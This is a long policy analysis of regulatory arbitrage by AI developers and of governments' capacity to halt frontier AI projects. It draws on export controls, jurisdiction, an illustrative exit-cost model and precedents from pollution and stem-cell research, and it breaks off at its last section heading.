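# Regulatory arbitrage by AI developers and governments' capacity to halt risky AI projects

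## What regulatory arbitrage is and what halting an AI project requires

Regulatory arbitrage is the practice of arranging where, or in what legal form, an activity takes place so that a lighter rule applies to it. Companies have long used it to lower their taxes and to escape strict banking and privacy laws. It matters for AI because it could make it harder for a government to stop a dangerous project at a frontier AI developer, a company that trains general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability. For example, a company ordered to stop a training run might switch off the machines in its home country but still rent data centres in two other countries, employ engineers in a third and keep copies of the half-trained model in all three. Whether the order stops the project then depends on how much of it the government can find and has the power to shut down.

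### Arbitrage and its neighbours

In *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (2019), the law professor Elizabeth Pollman collects several definitions of regulatory arbitrage. In one, by the legal scholar Victor Fleischer, a company exploits a mismatch between what it does and how the law treats it. His example is a company that would run best as a Delaware corporation but incorporates in Bermuda to save tax, though its business is the same either way. Lawyers call this jurisdictional arbitrage because it exploits a difference between two countries' laws. Facebook did this in 2018, shortly before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, when it changed its terms so that its US headquarters, under laxer privacy law, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users whom its Irish office had covered until then.

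Categorical arbitrage means changing an activity's legal category without moving the activity elsewhere. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals to produce seeds with similar qualities that fell outside the legal definition (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025, *Red Teaming AI Policy*).

Regulatory flight is the form of arbitrage in which a company moves itself or its work to another jurisdiction. Tshilidzi Marwala, in United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, compares it to merchants avoiding a king's tax by docking a few miles further along the coast. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the firms that rent out computing power, describes the risk that AI companies relocate or move only their workloads to places with lower standards.

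Four other responses to regulation look similar and need separate names.

- **Ordinary compliance** means bearing the cost of the rule. A company that sells a high-risk AI system in the EU can document, test and adapt it as the EU AI Act requires. Estimates that Yew and colleagues cite put the cost at up to €400,000 for some systems and models.
- **Evasion** breaks the rule. People who smuggle AI chips past US export restrictions do this, often in batches of a few thousand, according to Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an analysis from an AI safety research group.
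- **Lobbying** tries to change the rule. The electric scooter company Bird did not confine itself to cities with favourable laws, since that would have limited its growth. After setbacks in some cities, as Pollman (2019), in *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage*, describes, it used support from its riders and lobbied its way back under new rules.
- **Regulatory capture** is the steering of a public authority towards the interests of the industry it regulates. Critics often cite the US Minerals Management Service, which let BP and dozens of other companies drill in the Gulf of Mexico without the permits on endangered species that the law required.

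The border between arbitrage and evasion is the hardest to draw, and lawyers call conduct that falls on it "avoision". Yew and colleagues count a manoeuvre as avoision only if it complies with the letter of the law, runs against the law's intent and saves the company something. Companies have reason to do only what the letter of the AI Act requires, because compliance is costly and penalties run up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue.

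Lobbying is also easy to confuse with regulatory capture. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues call a policy outcome capture only if it is against the public interest and industry influence produced it. A company that persuades a legislature to adopt a good rule therefore hasn't captured it, and some industry input is desirable because regulators lack technical knowledge. In 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024, most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured, though many worried about the level of industry influence.

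Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) define capture more broadly in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They list 27 mechanisms and find 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. One of the most common categories is "elusion of law", which includes violations and contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. Much of that would count here as evasion or arbitrage rather than capture, so their tally cannot show that the situation has worsened since the 2024 interviews.

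### The parts of a project

A frontier project has six parts that a government could act on, and they differ a great deal in how readily they travel.

| Part | What a government can do | How easily the developer can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute: the chips and data centres that train and run models | Inspect it, shut it off, block the supply of new chips | With difficulty: a frontier company needs chips by the million, in large fixed buildings |
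| Model weights: the learned numbers that make up a trained model | Forbid their transfer, require security around them | Easily: they are files |
| Staff | Restrict who may work on the project, prosecute its leaders | Easily one by one; slowly and in full view by the hundred |
| Money | Freeze accounts, block transactions | Quickly, as long as banks cooperate |
| Corporate entity | License it, fine it, order it to stop | Easily on paper, but the rest of the project stays where it was |
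| Customers | Bar the developer from selling to them | Not at all: the developer can only serve them or give them up |

Compute attracts the most attention because it is hard to hide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that frontier development relies on "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure" and on chips from a concentrated supply chain, and concludes that international rules could focus on five to ten companies. But the difficulty of moving chips protects a government less than it may seem to, because a developer can send the work to a suitable data centre abroad, if one already exists, without moving any chips.

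Weights pose the opposite problem because anyone who has them and enough compute can run the model, and copying them leaves the original in place. Redwood Research argues that a company could hardly take its weights abroad unnoticed, because a highly capable model that appeared without a long training run would arouse suspicion. That argument is strong if the company wants to sell the model, but weaker if it keeps the model for its own use.

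A few people and small sums of money can move quickly, but moving a whole company is harder. Redwood Research expects that a departure would involve hundreds if not thousands of staff, plus large transfers of capital that banks doing business in the US would have to refuse if the president blocked them. The president could do this under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which covers transactions with a foreign interest once the president has declared an emergency.

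The corporate entity is the easiest part of an AI developer to relocate, and the least useful to relocate alone. Apple kept billions in profits in subsidiaries that exploited differences between US and Irish law, and when Irish officials cracked down, it shifted the arrangement to Jersey without having to move its engineers. This matters for proposals such as the one published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, which would apply frontier regulation to companies rather than to each model, for instance once a company's yearly spending on AI research passes some amount. Such a threshold would have to count affiliates' spending together, or a group could stay under it by placing part of its spending in a foreign subsidiary.

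### Stopping development and stopping deployment

Halting development means imposing a binding stop on the training or internal improvement of a model, while halting deployment means imposing one on its release or on outside access to it. A government can take a finished model off the market while the developer trains the next one in private, or it can stop work on the next model and leave the current one on sale. After the US export-control order of June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide for 18 days. This shows how quickly customers can lose access to a model, but such a withdrawal does not in itself stop a training run.

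*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) divides the task further, into the powers to restrict training, post-training (later rounds of tuning that change what a trained model can do) and inference (running a finished model). Restricting training and post-training halts development. Inference is deployment when a customer runs the model, but it is development when the developer runs the same model to write code and plan experiments for its successor, even if no customer ever sees the model.

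Some people in the industry are worried about this internal use. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. An order that only barred sales would not restrict that research.

Halting deployment is also much easier to check, because customers notice within minutes when a service disappears, whereas outsiders cannot readily tell whether a cluster of chips has stopped training. But waiting until deployment is risky. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) calls for intervention during development, at deployment and afterwards, because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and models can spread fast. Once someone has stolen or published the weights, an order to the developer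 can no longer stop every copy.

### Where a state's orders reach

A state can claim jurisdiction over a project on three bases. The first is territory, which lets a state send inspectors into any data centre on its soil, whoever owns the machines. The second is nationality, which lets a state bind its citizens and the companies formed under its law for what they do abroad. In the opening example, the home government could order the company to stop the work in all three foreign countries, but it could not send its own officers to check that the company had complied.

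The third basis is access to the state's market, and the EU AI Act makes the fullest use of it. The Act covers models and systems that a provider places on the EU market, as well as some foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. It also requires certain foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU. Some commentators read these provisions as an attempt to remove the gains from relocating, but Yew and colleagues argue that companies can still escape the Act by keeping their models at a distance from the EU market. The Act also doesn't cover a developer that trains a model abroad and offers neither the model nor its output to anyone in the EU, so market access is a far better basis for halting deployment than for halting development.

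A law has extraterritorial reach when it applies to conduct or companies outside the state's territory. The main US instrument of this kind for AI is export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. They are set out in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs. Redwood Research points out that a company is exporting controlled chips even when it ships its own chips to its own foreign data centre. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the US also counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export, so a licence requirement can shut a developer's foreign engineers out of their own project. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public rulemaking, by sending it an "is informed" letter.

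All these rules apply only when there is a transfer. If a developer trains a model in Texas with an entirely American staff and shares it with no foreigner, it has exported nothing, so export controls alone offer little ground for stopping it.

### The capacity to halt

A government's capacity to impose either kind of halt has five components. The government needs **knowledge** that the project exists, where it runs and what the model can do. It needs legal **authority** to order the halt, **reach** over enough of the project's parts to make the order effective, and practical **means** to carry it out, such as inspectors and a way to shut off chips. It also needs the political **will** to accept the downsides of a halt. A halt can fail if even one of these components is missing.

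Other proposals list fewer requirements. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a scheme to temporarily halt training above a set amount of computation. The scheme needs technical limits in the hardware, a system for tracing chips and their users, and regulatory force, all working together. These correspond roughly to means, knowledge and authority. The list can leave out reach because the proposed regime is global, but a single government would have to include it.

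The tools for halting an AI project take years to build, so a government that starts only once it has decided on a halt will probably be too late. Barnett and colleagues graded these tools by technical readiness. They rated the tracking of chip shipments and periodic inspections of data centres as high, and location tracking built into the chips as low, the grade they gave to tools without a working prototype. The grades were preliminary estimates from July 2025, and at least the one for location tracking is out of date. In early 2026, Redwood Research wrote that the chip maker Nvidia had built the technology for verifying where chips are, though this does not mean that governments have put it to use.

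Relocation weakens a government's reach first. It also weakens knowledge, because the government cannot inspect a foreign site without the host country's consent, and means, because its officers cannot shut the project down there. Authority survives a move better, since a statute can still apply to a company abroad based on its nationality or market access. Relocation could even strengthen the will to act. Redwood Research predicts that if a frontier company tried to leave the US, the alarm would lead the president to take drastic measures to prevent it, though no such company has tried.

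Lobbying mainly affects authority and will. It can keep a power from becoming law or narrow it until it covers little. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to weaken the EU AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the compute thresholds that mark a model as advanced. In the US, companies can also seek preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, and this can remove a power a state already has. Lobbying affects knowledge less visibly. Policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to people who have it, and, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes, those people often work for dominant technology companies with a stake in the answer.

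An exit threat, which joins the two routes, is a company's statement that it will leave a jurisdiction, or withhold products from it, if a rule is adopted or enforced. The threat moves no chips or engineers, so it affects only the government's will to act, not its reach. It can work even if the company could not leave, as long as legislators believe it could. Governments are vulnerable to this pressure because they compete for the industry. Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that this competition forces them to weigh the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmented rules.

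## When leaving a jurisdiction pays

A company can easily threaten to leave a country, but leaving may ruin it. Whether a government should take the threat seriously depends on what the company would gain and lose by going. In their article on AI regulation, Lancieri, Laura Edelson and Stefan Bechtold model the decision as a game in which a government and a company take turns. They use words rather than mathematics to set out what each side can do and what makes each choice attractive.

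### One government and one company

The government moves first by deciding whether a new technology harms its citizens enough to justify a rule. If so, it normally regulates only what happens on its own territory, as most environmental, labour and criminal law does. Local rules are cheaper to enforce because the government already has police and officials there and can see what is going on.

The company can then comply, move the regulated activity to a country with a lighter rule while still selling to customers in the first country, or withdraw from that market. Lancieri's article calls moving "evasion," but "regulatory flight" is more accurate because a company can move without breaking any law.

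How easily a company can move abroad and still serve its old market depends on its product. A car maker can build its cars abroad, but it still has to bring them in through a port, where officials can seize them. Smugglers can get drugs past the same officials because drugs are small, valuable and easy to disguise. A digital product doesn't pass through a port, so a company can supply it from anywhere. Online casinos, for example, serve customers in countries that forbid gambling. Governments can block the casinos' websites, but this is difficult and can have side effects.

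Google Books is the closest of the article's examples to AI. Google scanned the books in the US, where it could rely on the fair-use defence, and offered the service in Europe too. Copyright law is territorial, so Google arguably escaped liability in the EU because the copying took place elsewhere. An AI developer could try the same thing by training a model in a permissive country and selling access to it in a strict one.

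In the last step, the government either tolerates the move or extends its rule across the border. US and EU antitrust authorities extended their rules when international cartels became common, and they now prosecute agreements that raise prices at home, wherever the companies made them. The US Congress did something similar in 2018, when it passed the CLOUD Act after an appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails it stored in Europe. The act requires US companies to hand over data under a warrant or subpoena wherever the servers are.

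The game can end in four ways:

- The government passes no rule, because it thinks the technology is harmless or that policing flight would cost more than the rule is worth.
- Companies comply, because moving is too expensive or because they expect the government to reach them abroad anyway.
- Some companies comply and others move, and the government puts up with this because it cannot stop all of them.
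- Companies withdraw from the market, because they can neither bear the rule nor get around it.

A company's decision to leave depends as much on what it expects the government to do next as on the rule itself. A company that could move cheaply might still stay because it expects the government to extend the rule abroad as soon as the company leaves. Lancieri thinks this partly explains why flight seems fairly rare, even among companies that sell digital products. A government's record of extending its laws abroad may therefore be enough to deter companies from leaving.

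### The exit condition

The company's choice can be written as an inequality. Leaving pays if

C > M + L + K + S

where C is the compliance cost that the company saves, M is the one-off cost of moving, L is the profit it loses from customers it can no longer serve, K is the cost of replacing the compute it leaves behind, and S is the cost of relocating or losing staff. All five cover the same period. C is only the difference between complying at home and complying in the new country, because the new country will have some rules too. L is close to zero if the government lets the company keep selling from abroad, but it is the whole profit from the home market if the government shuts the company out.

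The figures below are invented. The small developer has 40 employees, rents its compute from a cloud company and sells mostly abroad. The frontier developer owns data centres in its home country and earns much of its profit there.

| Invented figures, in $ million over five years | Small developer | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| C: compliance cost saved | 12 | 2,000 |
| M: cost of moving | 2 | 1,000 |
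| L: lost market | 1 | 30,000 |
| K: replacing compute | 1 | 20,000 |
| S: staff | 3 | 5,000 |
| Total cost of leaving | 7 | 56,000 |
| Net result of leaving | Gain of 5 | Loss of 54,000 |

The small developer leaves and the frontier developer stays. The frontier developer would stay even if moving lost it none of its home customers, because the other costs of moving total $26 billion. These results depend on the numbers used, but the general pattern is plausible because a small company that rents everything has much less to leave behind than a frontier company.

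The company also has to consider the chance, p, that the government will extend the rule abroad and wipe out the saving. The expected saving is then (1 − p) × C. For the small developer, this exceeds the $7 million cost of leaving only if p is below about 42%.

A company that leaves to escape a halt saves the entire profit it expects from the forbidden project, rather than just the cost of tests and paperwork. Suppose the frontier developer expects to earn $80 billion from the model in other countries. That exceeds the $56 billion cost of leaving, so going abroad pays if the company sees less than a 30% chance that the government can stop the project there too. A company that would never leave to avoid safety tests might therefore consider leaving to avoid a ban. But a government alarmed enough to order a halt would probably also try to block the chips and money that the company needs to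 restart, which could make K and M far larger than in the table.

The inequality assumes that the company wants to maximise profit. Founders who think they are building the most important technology in history may accept a large financial loss to finish it, though their investors may refuse to let them. Both possibilities are hard to quantify.

### When an exit threat is credible

A threat to leave is credible if the company would still want to leave after the government ignored the threat. By then the rule is in force, and the company faces the same inequality as if it had never made the threat. In the invented example, the small developer would leave, but the frontier developer would stay because leaving would lose it $56 billion and save it only $2 billion in compliance costs. A government that knew these figures could safely ignore the frontier developer's threat.

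Governments usually don't know how much a rule would cost a company or how much it would cost the company to move, and the company has an incentive to exaggerate the first and understate the second. Its actions are better evidence for legislators than its claims. If it has leased a data centre abroad and moved some of its engineers there, it has already paid part of the cost of leaving, so finishing the move would cost less and its threat to leave is more believable. This evidence is imperfect because companies also open foreign offices and data centres for ordinary business reasons.

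A threat to withdraw from a foreign market is much cheaper for a company to carry out than a threat to leave its home country. The company loses the profit from that market, but it can keep its headquarters, staff and compute where they are. Companies have carried out such threats. Google and Meta pulled services out of China, and they have also withdrawn services from Spain, Australia and Canada rather than comply with local rules. Apple and Meta have likewise held back AI models from Europe.

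A company that deals with many governments may leave a small market at a loss to convince the governments of larger ones that it is serious about leaving. This works best if the company can do without the small market. It doesn't work well against the home country, because a company that moves its headquarters and data centres as a demonstration has already taken most of the losses it hoped to avoid.

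Withholding a product also hurts some governments more than others. A government that wants its businesses to have the latest model is worse off if the developer withholds it, but one that wants to keep a dangerous model away from its citizens gets what it wanted. The threat to withhold a model therefore gives a developer little leverage against a halt on deployment, though it can be effective against a rule that the government hoped companies would follow while staying in the market.

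### Race to the bottom or Brussels effect

The model becomes more complicated when other governments get involved, because a company can offer them a share of what it saves by moving. Ireland, for example, promoted itself as a country with low taxes and light regulation inside the EU. Tech companies brought well-paid jobs and exports, which gave Ireland more reason to cater to them, while other EU countries bore some of the downsides. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched the incentives. In a summary of their article for the website ProMarket, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold go further and assert that tech companies captured the Irish privacy regulator to prevent enforcement of EU data protection law.

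In a race to the bottom, each government loosens its rules to attract or keep companies, and the others loosen theirs in response. This is most likely when companies can move the regulated activity without losing their customers, the host country gains a lot from their arrival, and most of the harm falls on other countries. Governments should be more careful with dangerous AI models, because an accident could hurt the host country too. But they would still have a reason to undercut each other, since the host would share that risk with the rest of the world while keeping the jobs and tax revenue.

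Access to a large market can give companies a reason to comply with its rules rather than leave. Companies even follow EU rules outside the EU because making one version of a product is cheaper than making several, which scholars call the Brussels effect. After the EU required USB-C charging ports, Apple put them in every iPhone from the iPhone 15 onwards, although it could have kept its own Lightning port elsewhere.

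Lancieri's article gives several conditions for one jurisdiction's strict rule to be followed elsewhere. The jurisdiction must have a large market and enough regulatory capacity to enforce the rule. What it regulates must be hard to move out of its reach and hard to split into different versions. Other governments must not care enough to insist on a different standard, as seems to have been the case with the Lightning port.

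Anderljung and colleagues, who included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, had already relied on this idea in 2023, in one of the early papers to discuss regulatory flight in frontier AI. They warned that strict rules could backfire if companies moved to places with weaker ones, and suggested applying the rules to the models that people in a jurisdiction can use. Few people would move to another country to get a different model, and companies would still want to sell in that jurisdiction. They also mentioned the "California effect", in which companies follow Californian rules outside the state.

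Like the EU AI Act, market-access rules govern deployment far better than development. Anderljung and colleagues included market access among their open questions, as one promising approach rather than a complete solution.

For AI, the Brussels effect is probably strongest for rules about how a company trains a model. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer would rather not do it twice, so if a large market requires a certain kind of training, customers everywhere may get a model trained that way. Rules about who may use a model, or what warnings it must display, are much easier to apply in one country at a time. But a developer can also respond to a strict training rule by releasing the model everywhere except in the market that has the rule, in which case the rule doesn't spread.

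Whether countries harmonise their rules depends on how much governments disagree and how much companies lose by making different versions of a product. If adapting a product is cheap, countries can keep their own rules, as they do in consumer protection. If it is expensive but governments want similar things, they may harmonise, as they partly did for company mergers. If they disagree strongly, they may each insist on their own rules even when adapting products is expensive, as many do for online content.

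Lancieri's article predicts that AI will mostly follow this last path, with some cooperation between allies, because governments see leadership in AI as a matter of national security. It therefore expects neither worldwide rules nor a Brussels effect. Bertuzzi and Miller (2026), in *AI companies face trans-Atlantic regulatory ‘sandwich’*, describe a situation that looks less fragmented, at least for the largest companies. California can influence AI models from the start because most of the leading developers are there, and Europe can push the same companies to comply because its market is too large and profitable to give up easily. A developer that moved its work out of California would weaken California's influence but not Europe's, which depends on where the customers are.

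### What happened in other fields

Economists have studied a similar question about pollution for decades. According to the pollution haven hypothesis, strict environmental rules lead companies to move dirty production to countries with weaker rules. Carril-Caccia, Cuadros and Milgram Baleix (2026), in *Environmental regulation and FDI*, tested this with 79,696 foreign investment projects in manufacturing between 2003 and 2018. They used a gravity model, which estimates the flow of investment between two countries from factors such as the size of their economies and the barriers between them. They measured strictness with a World Economic Forum survey of executives about how strict the rules are and how consistently governments enforce them.

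Stricter rules at home had no significant effect on the total number of projects abroad, which included both purchases of existing companies and new sites. But when a country's rules became 10% stricter, its companies bought about 3% more foreign companies, while the number of new sites did not change significantly. For countries such as Canada or Japan, a 3% increase is three or four extra acquisitions. The increase is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5% level.

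The effects were larger when dirty industries in rich countries invested in poorer ones. In these cases, 10% stricter rules at home went with 15.9% more acquisitions and 7.5% more new sites. For the US, this would mean nearly six extra acquisitions on top of an average of 36, and about five extra new sites on top of 72. The result for acquisitions is statistically strong, but the one for new sites is again significant only at the 10% level. Between rich countries, stricter rules at home had no significant effect on dirty investment abroad, but 10% stricter rules in the host country went with about 7% fewer new dirty sites, also significant only at the 10% level. In clean industries, stricter rules at home went with 5.8% fewer new sites in other rich countries, as if the rules had encouraged companies to stay.

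Carril-Caccia and colleagues suggest that companies prefer acquisitions because buying an existing factory saves them much of the cost of building a new one. An existing factory may also be exempt from the newest rules, which often apply only to new plants. Among poorer countries, those with the weakest rules did not attract significantly more dirty investment. Companies seem to have wanted to escape strict rules at home without necessarily seeking the weakest rules available.

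These results do not show how much production moved, because the paper counted projects rather than closures or jobs, and a company that buys a foreign factory may keep its old one open. The working paper has not been peer reviewed. It also tests many combinations of industry, country and type of investment, so a few of its weaker results could be due to chance.

Other researchers disagree about how large the effect is and whether it exists. Rezza (2015), in *A meta-analysis of FDI and environmental regulations*, pooled published and unpublished papers to see whether differences in research design could explain their conflicting results. Karlsson (2025) wrote that the evidence for pollution havens had traditionally been weak, and that many recent studies supported the hypothesis but none used a gravity model of trade consistent with economic theory. Carril-Caccia and colleagues discuss a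 study by Bialek and Weichenrieder, which found that strict rules in the host country discouraged German companies from building polluting plants there. Carril-Caccia and colleagues themselves found no such effect across their whole sample, only the weak one between rich countries. The safest reading is that some dirty industries move some of their investment, but most companies stay where they are.

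Stem-cell research is closer to AI in that it depends more on knowledge and skilled people than on factories. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use private or state money for new lines, but those who also had federal grants had to keep the two kinds of work in separate laboratories. The existing lines were often of limited use because mouse cells had contaminated most of them.

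In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) counted how often later papers from the US and other countries cited the field's most important papers from before the policy. They then did the same for papers on RNA interference, another breakthrough in biology from the same period that the policy did not affect, and compared the two patterns. This comparison, which economists call difference-in-differences, helps to separate the effect of the policy from trends that affected all of biology, such as the growth of science outside the US.

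After the policy, US output was 35–40% below the level Furman and colleagues would have expected without it. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and US research recovered between 2004 and 2007. Scientists at elite universities recovered almost completely, and work with foreign partners suffered less than purely American work. Furman and colleagues also talked to scientists in the field and concluded that elite universities had found other funding, and that collaborating with researchers in less restrictive countries was another way to continue. So some of the work moved, but mainly through partnerships, and the study does not show large numbers of scientists leaving the US.

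Not everyone agrees that the policy was a restriction. The federal government had funded no research on human embryonic stem cells before 2001, and by 2005 it was spending about $24 million a year on it. *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argued that the policy increased funding worldwide by prompting US states, companies and philanthropists to step in. That fits the recovery after 2003, but it doesn't contradict the earlier drop. Citations are also an indirect measure of research, and they could mislead if scientists changed which papers they cited to avoid attention from funders.

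Gain-of-function virology, in which scientists give a virus new or stronger abilities, is a less informative case. In October 2014, the US government paused federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread, and it lifted the pause in December 2017. As with stem cells, the government withheld money but did not ban the research. But the pause covered few projects and lasted only three years, which is little time to set up a high-security laboratory elsewhere. Scientists also disagreed about which experiments counted as gain-of-function. To find out how much work moved abroad, researchers would need to agree on a definition and compare US and foreign output with that of a similar field, as Furman and colleagues did. Without that comparison, the pause is not good evidence either that scientists move their work or that they stay.

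### How AI differs

AI models are easier to supply from abroad than most of the products in the pollution studies. A developer can serve customers on another continent over the internet, without the shipping that a relocated steel mill would need. Distance from customers alone is therefore unlikely to stop a developer from moving.

The cheapest ways of moving in these other fields used facilities that already existed abroad. Manufacturers bought foreign factories instead of building them, and stem-cell scientists worked with foreign laboratories. An AI developer could similarly rent a foreign data centre or give the work to a partner that has one.

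But frontier AI depends on far more specialised equipment than a stem-cell laboratory, and few places have enough of it. A government that controls the supply of chips can make K much larger even after a company has decided to leave, which no environmental ministry can do to a manufacturer. This advantage could shrink if training became cheap. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their proposals assumed highly capable models would keep needing large amounts of resources. According to Lancieri's article, good training data will become a more important bottleneck than chips. Data is easier to move than a data centre, although governments could restrict access to it, as China already does with some data about its citizens.

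There are also only a handful of companies at the frontier of AI. The pollution studies measure averages over thousands of investments, where a 3% change means a few extra deals. An average is little help in predicting what any one AI company will do. If nine out of ten stay and the last one continues a dangerous project abroad, the government has failed to stop the project even though leaving is rare.

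Delays also matter more in AI than in stem-cell research. The drop in US stem-cell research lasted two or three years before scientists found ways around the policy, which was a setback for the field. AI developers replace their best models within months, so even a temporary halt could give a government time to test a model or negotiate with other countries. However, this fast pace works against the government if a developer can restart abroad quickly.

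The most important difference is that a halt would leave a developer no legal way to continue in the jurisdiction. Environmental rules made production more expensive, and the limits on stem cells and virology took away public money, but in all three cases companies or scientists could legally continue at home. We therefore cannot use the small effects in the pollution studies to predict how a frontier developer would respond to a halt, since the developer would be giving up a whole project rather than paying a little more to carry it out.

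## Whether a frontier AI developer can leave its home country

In early 2026, Redwood Research argued that the leading AI companies probably cannot leave the US, even if they badly want to. They might want to because of strict federal rules, a decline in American democracy or a government that punishes companies it dislikes. Anthropic had recently faced threats of losing all its defence contracts after a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. If Redwood Research is right, AI companies' threats to relocate, which they have used before to oppose regulation, would lose credibility.

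The argument that a frontier AI developer cannot free itself from the US government by moving abroad rests on five claims. The company would have to take its chips, staff, money and model weights with it. The president can block this without asking Congress. The company is too large to move in secret. If it abandoned what it has in the US and started again elsewhere, it would fall behind its competitors. Finally, the president would want to stop it. If even one of these claims is false, a company might get out. Newer figures and the events of June 2026 make it possible to check most of them.

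### What a company would have to take with it

A company could register in Toronto and keep training its models in Ohio, but the US government could still order the Ohio data centre to stop serving it. Redwood Research therefore treats a company as independent only if it no longer relies on American cloud providers.

Leaving the US would be difficult for a frontier AI developer because most of the world's AI compute is there. *Geopolitics of AI*, a regularly updated page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware, puts 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 in the US and about 10% in China. Epoch AI's May 2025 count gave the US about three-quarters and China 15%. The newer figures come from customs records and the older ones from a list of large chip clusters, so the difference between them isn't evidence that compute is leaving the US.

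Neither count shows where each developer's own compute is, and Redwood Research found no good estimates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) provides some of the missing data. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
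| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Rented, mostly from cloud partners such as Microsoft |
| Anthropic | Probably over 1 million | Rented, mostly from Amazon and Google; about 500,000 in Indiana |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Mostly its own two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee |
| Google DeepMind | Perhaps just under half of Google's 4 to 5 million | Google's own chips |
| Meta's AI lab | Probably less than OpenAI | Mostly Meta's own chips |

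These estimates are tentative, but they point to an obstacle that Redwood Research barely discusses. OpenAI and Anthropic own few of the chips they use, so they could not ship those chips abroad even with a licence. They would need Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run their models from another country, and those companies would still have to obey the US government there. A developer that wants to avoid American providers also has a shrinking share of the market to choose from. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

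US developers have reasons to build data centres abroad, even if they plan to remain American. A discussion published by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that covers AI risk, mentions faster construction, the danger of keeping all computing in one country and local opposition to data centres in the US, but adds that companies can spread out only to a limited extent. Redwood Research says Saudi Arabia may build more sites, but Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that the war in Iran could disrupt investment from the Gulf. The world's largest AI data centre is still xAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of its capacity.

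### The power to block a departure

Under the Export Administration Regulations, the president can change the list of controlled items at will. The US has already used these rules to cut Huawei off from American products, and Redwood Research treats this as a precedent for using them against a company that tries to take its chips abroad.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the US president restrict transfers of money and other assets, as well as chips, in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Even a company that moved no chips would have to pay foreign landlords and suppliers. The president could block those payments and forbid the transfer of model weights, and anyone who violated these orders would risk prison.

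The International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires a threat from abroad. That could be hard to show if the company causing concern is American, but Redwood Research argues that presidents and courts have read the requirement broadly and that powerful AI outside US control would probably meet it. It also argues that a recent ruling against tariffs President Trump imposed under the act should not protect a departing company, because tariffs are taxes, whereas a ban on transactions is an outright restriction. No court has had to decide whether these arguments are right, since no frontier company has tried to leave.

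Neither power requires a vote in Congress. According to Redwood Research, nationalisation would require one, because a president cannot seize private property without Congress's consent, and the parts of the Defense Production Act that might have allowed it have expired. A president could therefore stop a developer from leaving well before he could nationalise it.

Redwood Research wrote mostly about chips and money, but in June 2026, after it made this argument, the US government applied export controls to AI models themselves. The government told Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for any foreign national, according to *The Anthropic episode*, an analysis by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The order affected even some of Anthropic's own staff (Jones, 2026, *US clampdown on Anthropic models sends EU sovereignty surge into overdrive*). A similar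 order could stop a departing company from sharing its models with a new foreign office or with the foreign engineers it hoped to take along.

IAPP thinks the government most likely chose export controls because no other legal tool was immediately available. Officials trying to stop a developer from leaving suddenly would have the same problem, so they might well use export controls too. But the June order concerned access to models, not relocation, and critics question whether export controls were the right tool even for that.

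The government has the least time to react when a company moves its model weights. Redwood Research writes that moving them abroad would be illegal, but this is true only if the government has already restricted them. If a company sends a copy abroad before then, the US can still prosecute the company's leaders, but the copy will remain abroad.

### Leaving in secret

Redwood Research thinks a frontier company could not smuggle its chips out, because it would have to move far more at once than smugglers usually do. Comparing against single shipments understates how much smugglers move in total. Epoch AI estimates that they brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its middle estimate is 660,000, about two-fifths of all the compute OpenAI used at the end of that year.

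Even so, a frontier company could hardly copy the smugglers. The smuggling took years and involved many separate sellers. The cases Epoch AI collected range from a college student with a few chips to traders who moved several thousand. A frontier company would have to empty a few enormous buildings, and if it rented them, the owner would be the first to notice. Any shipping company, bank or adviser that helped would also be breaking the law.

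Smuggling on this scale also leaves traces in trade statistics. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI published this finding in September 2026, long after most of the chips would have arrived. Statistics alone would therefore be too slow to stop anyone, but a government would not need them to notice that one of its best-known companies was moving out.

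### Starting again without the assets

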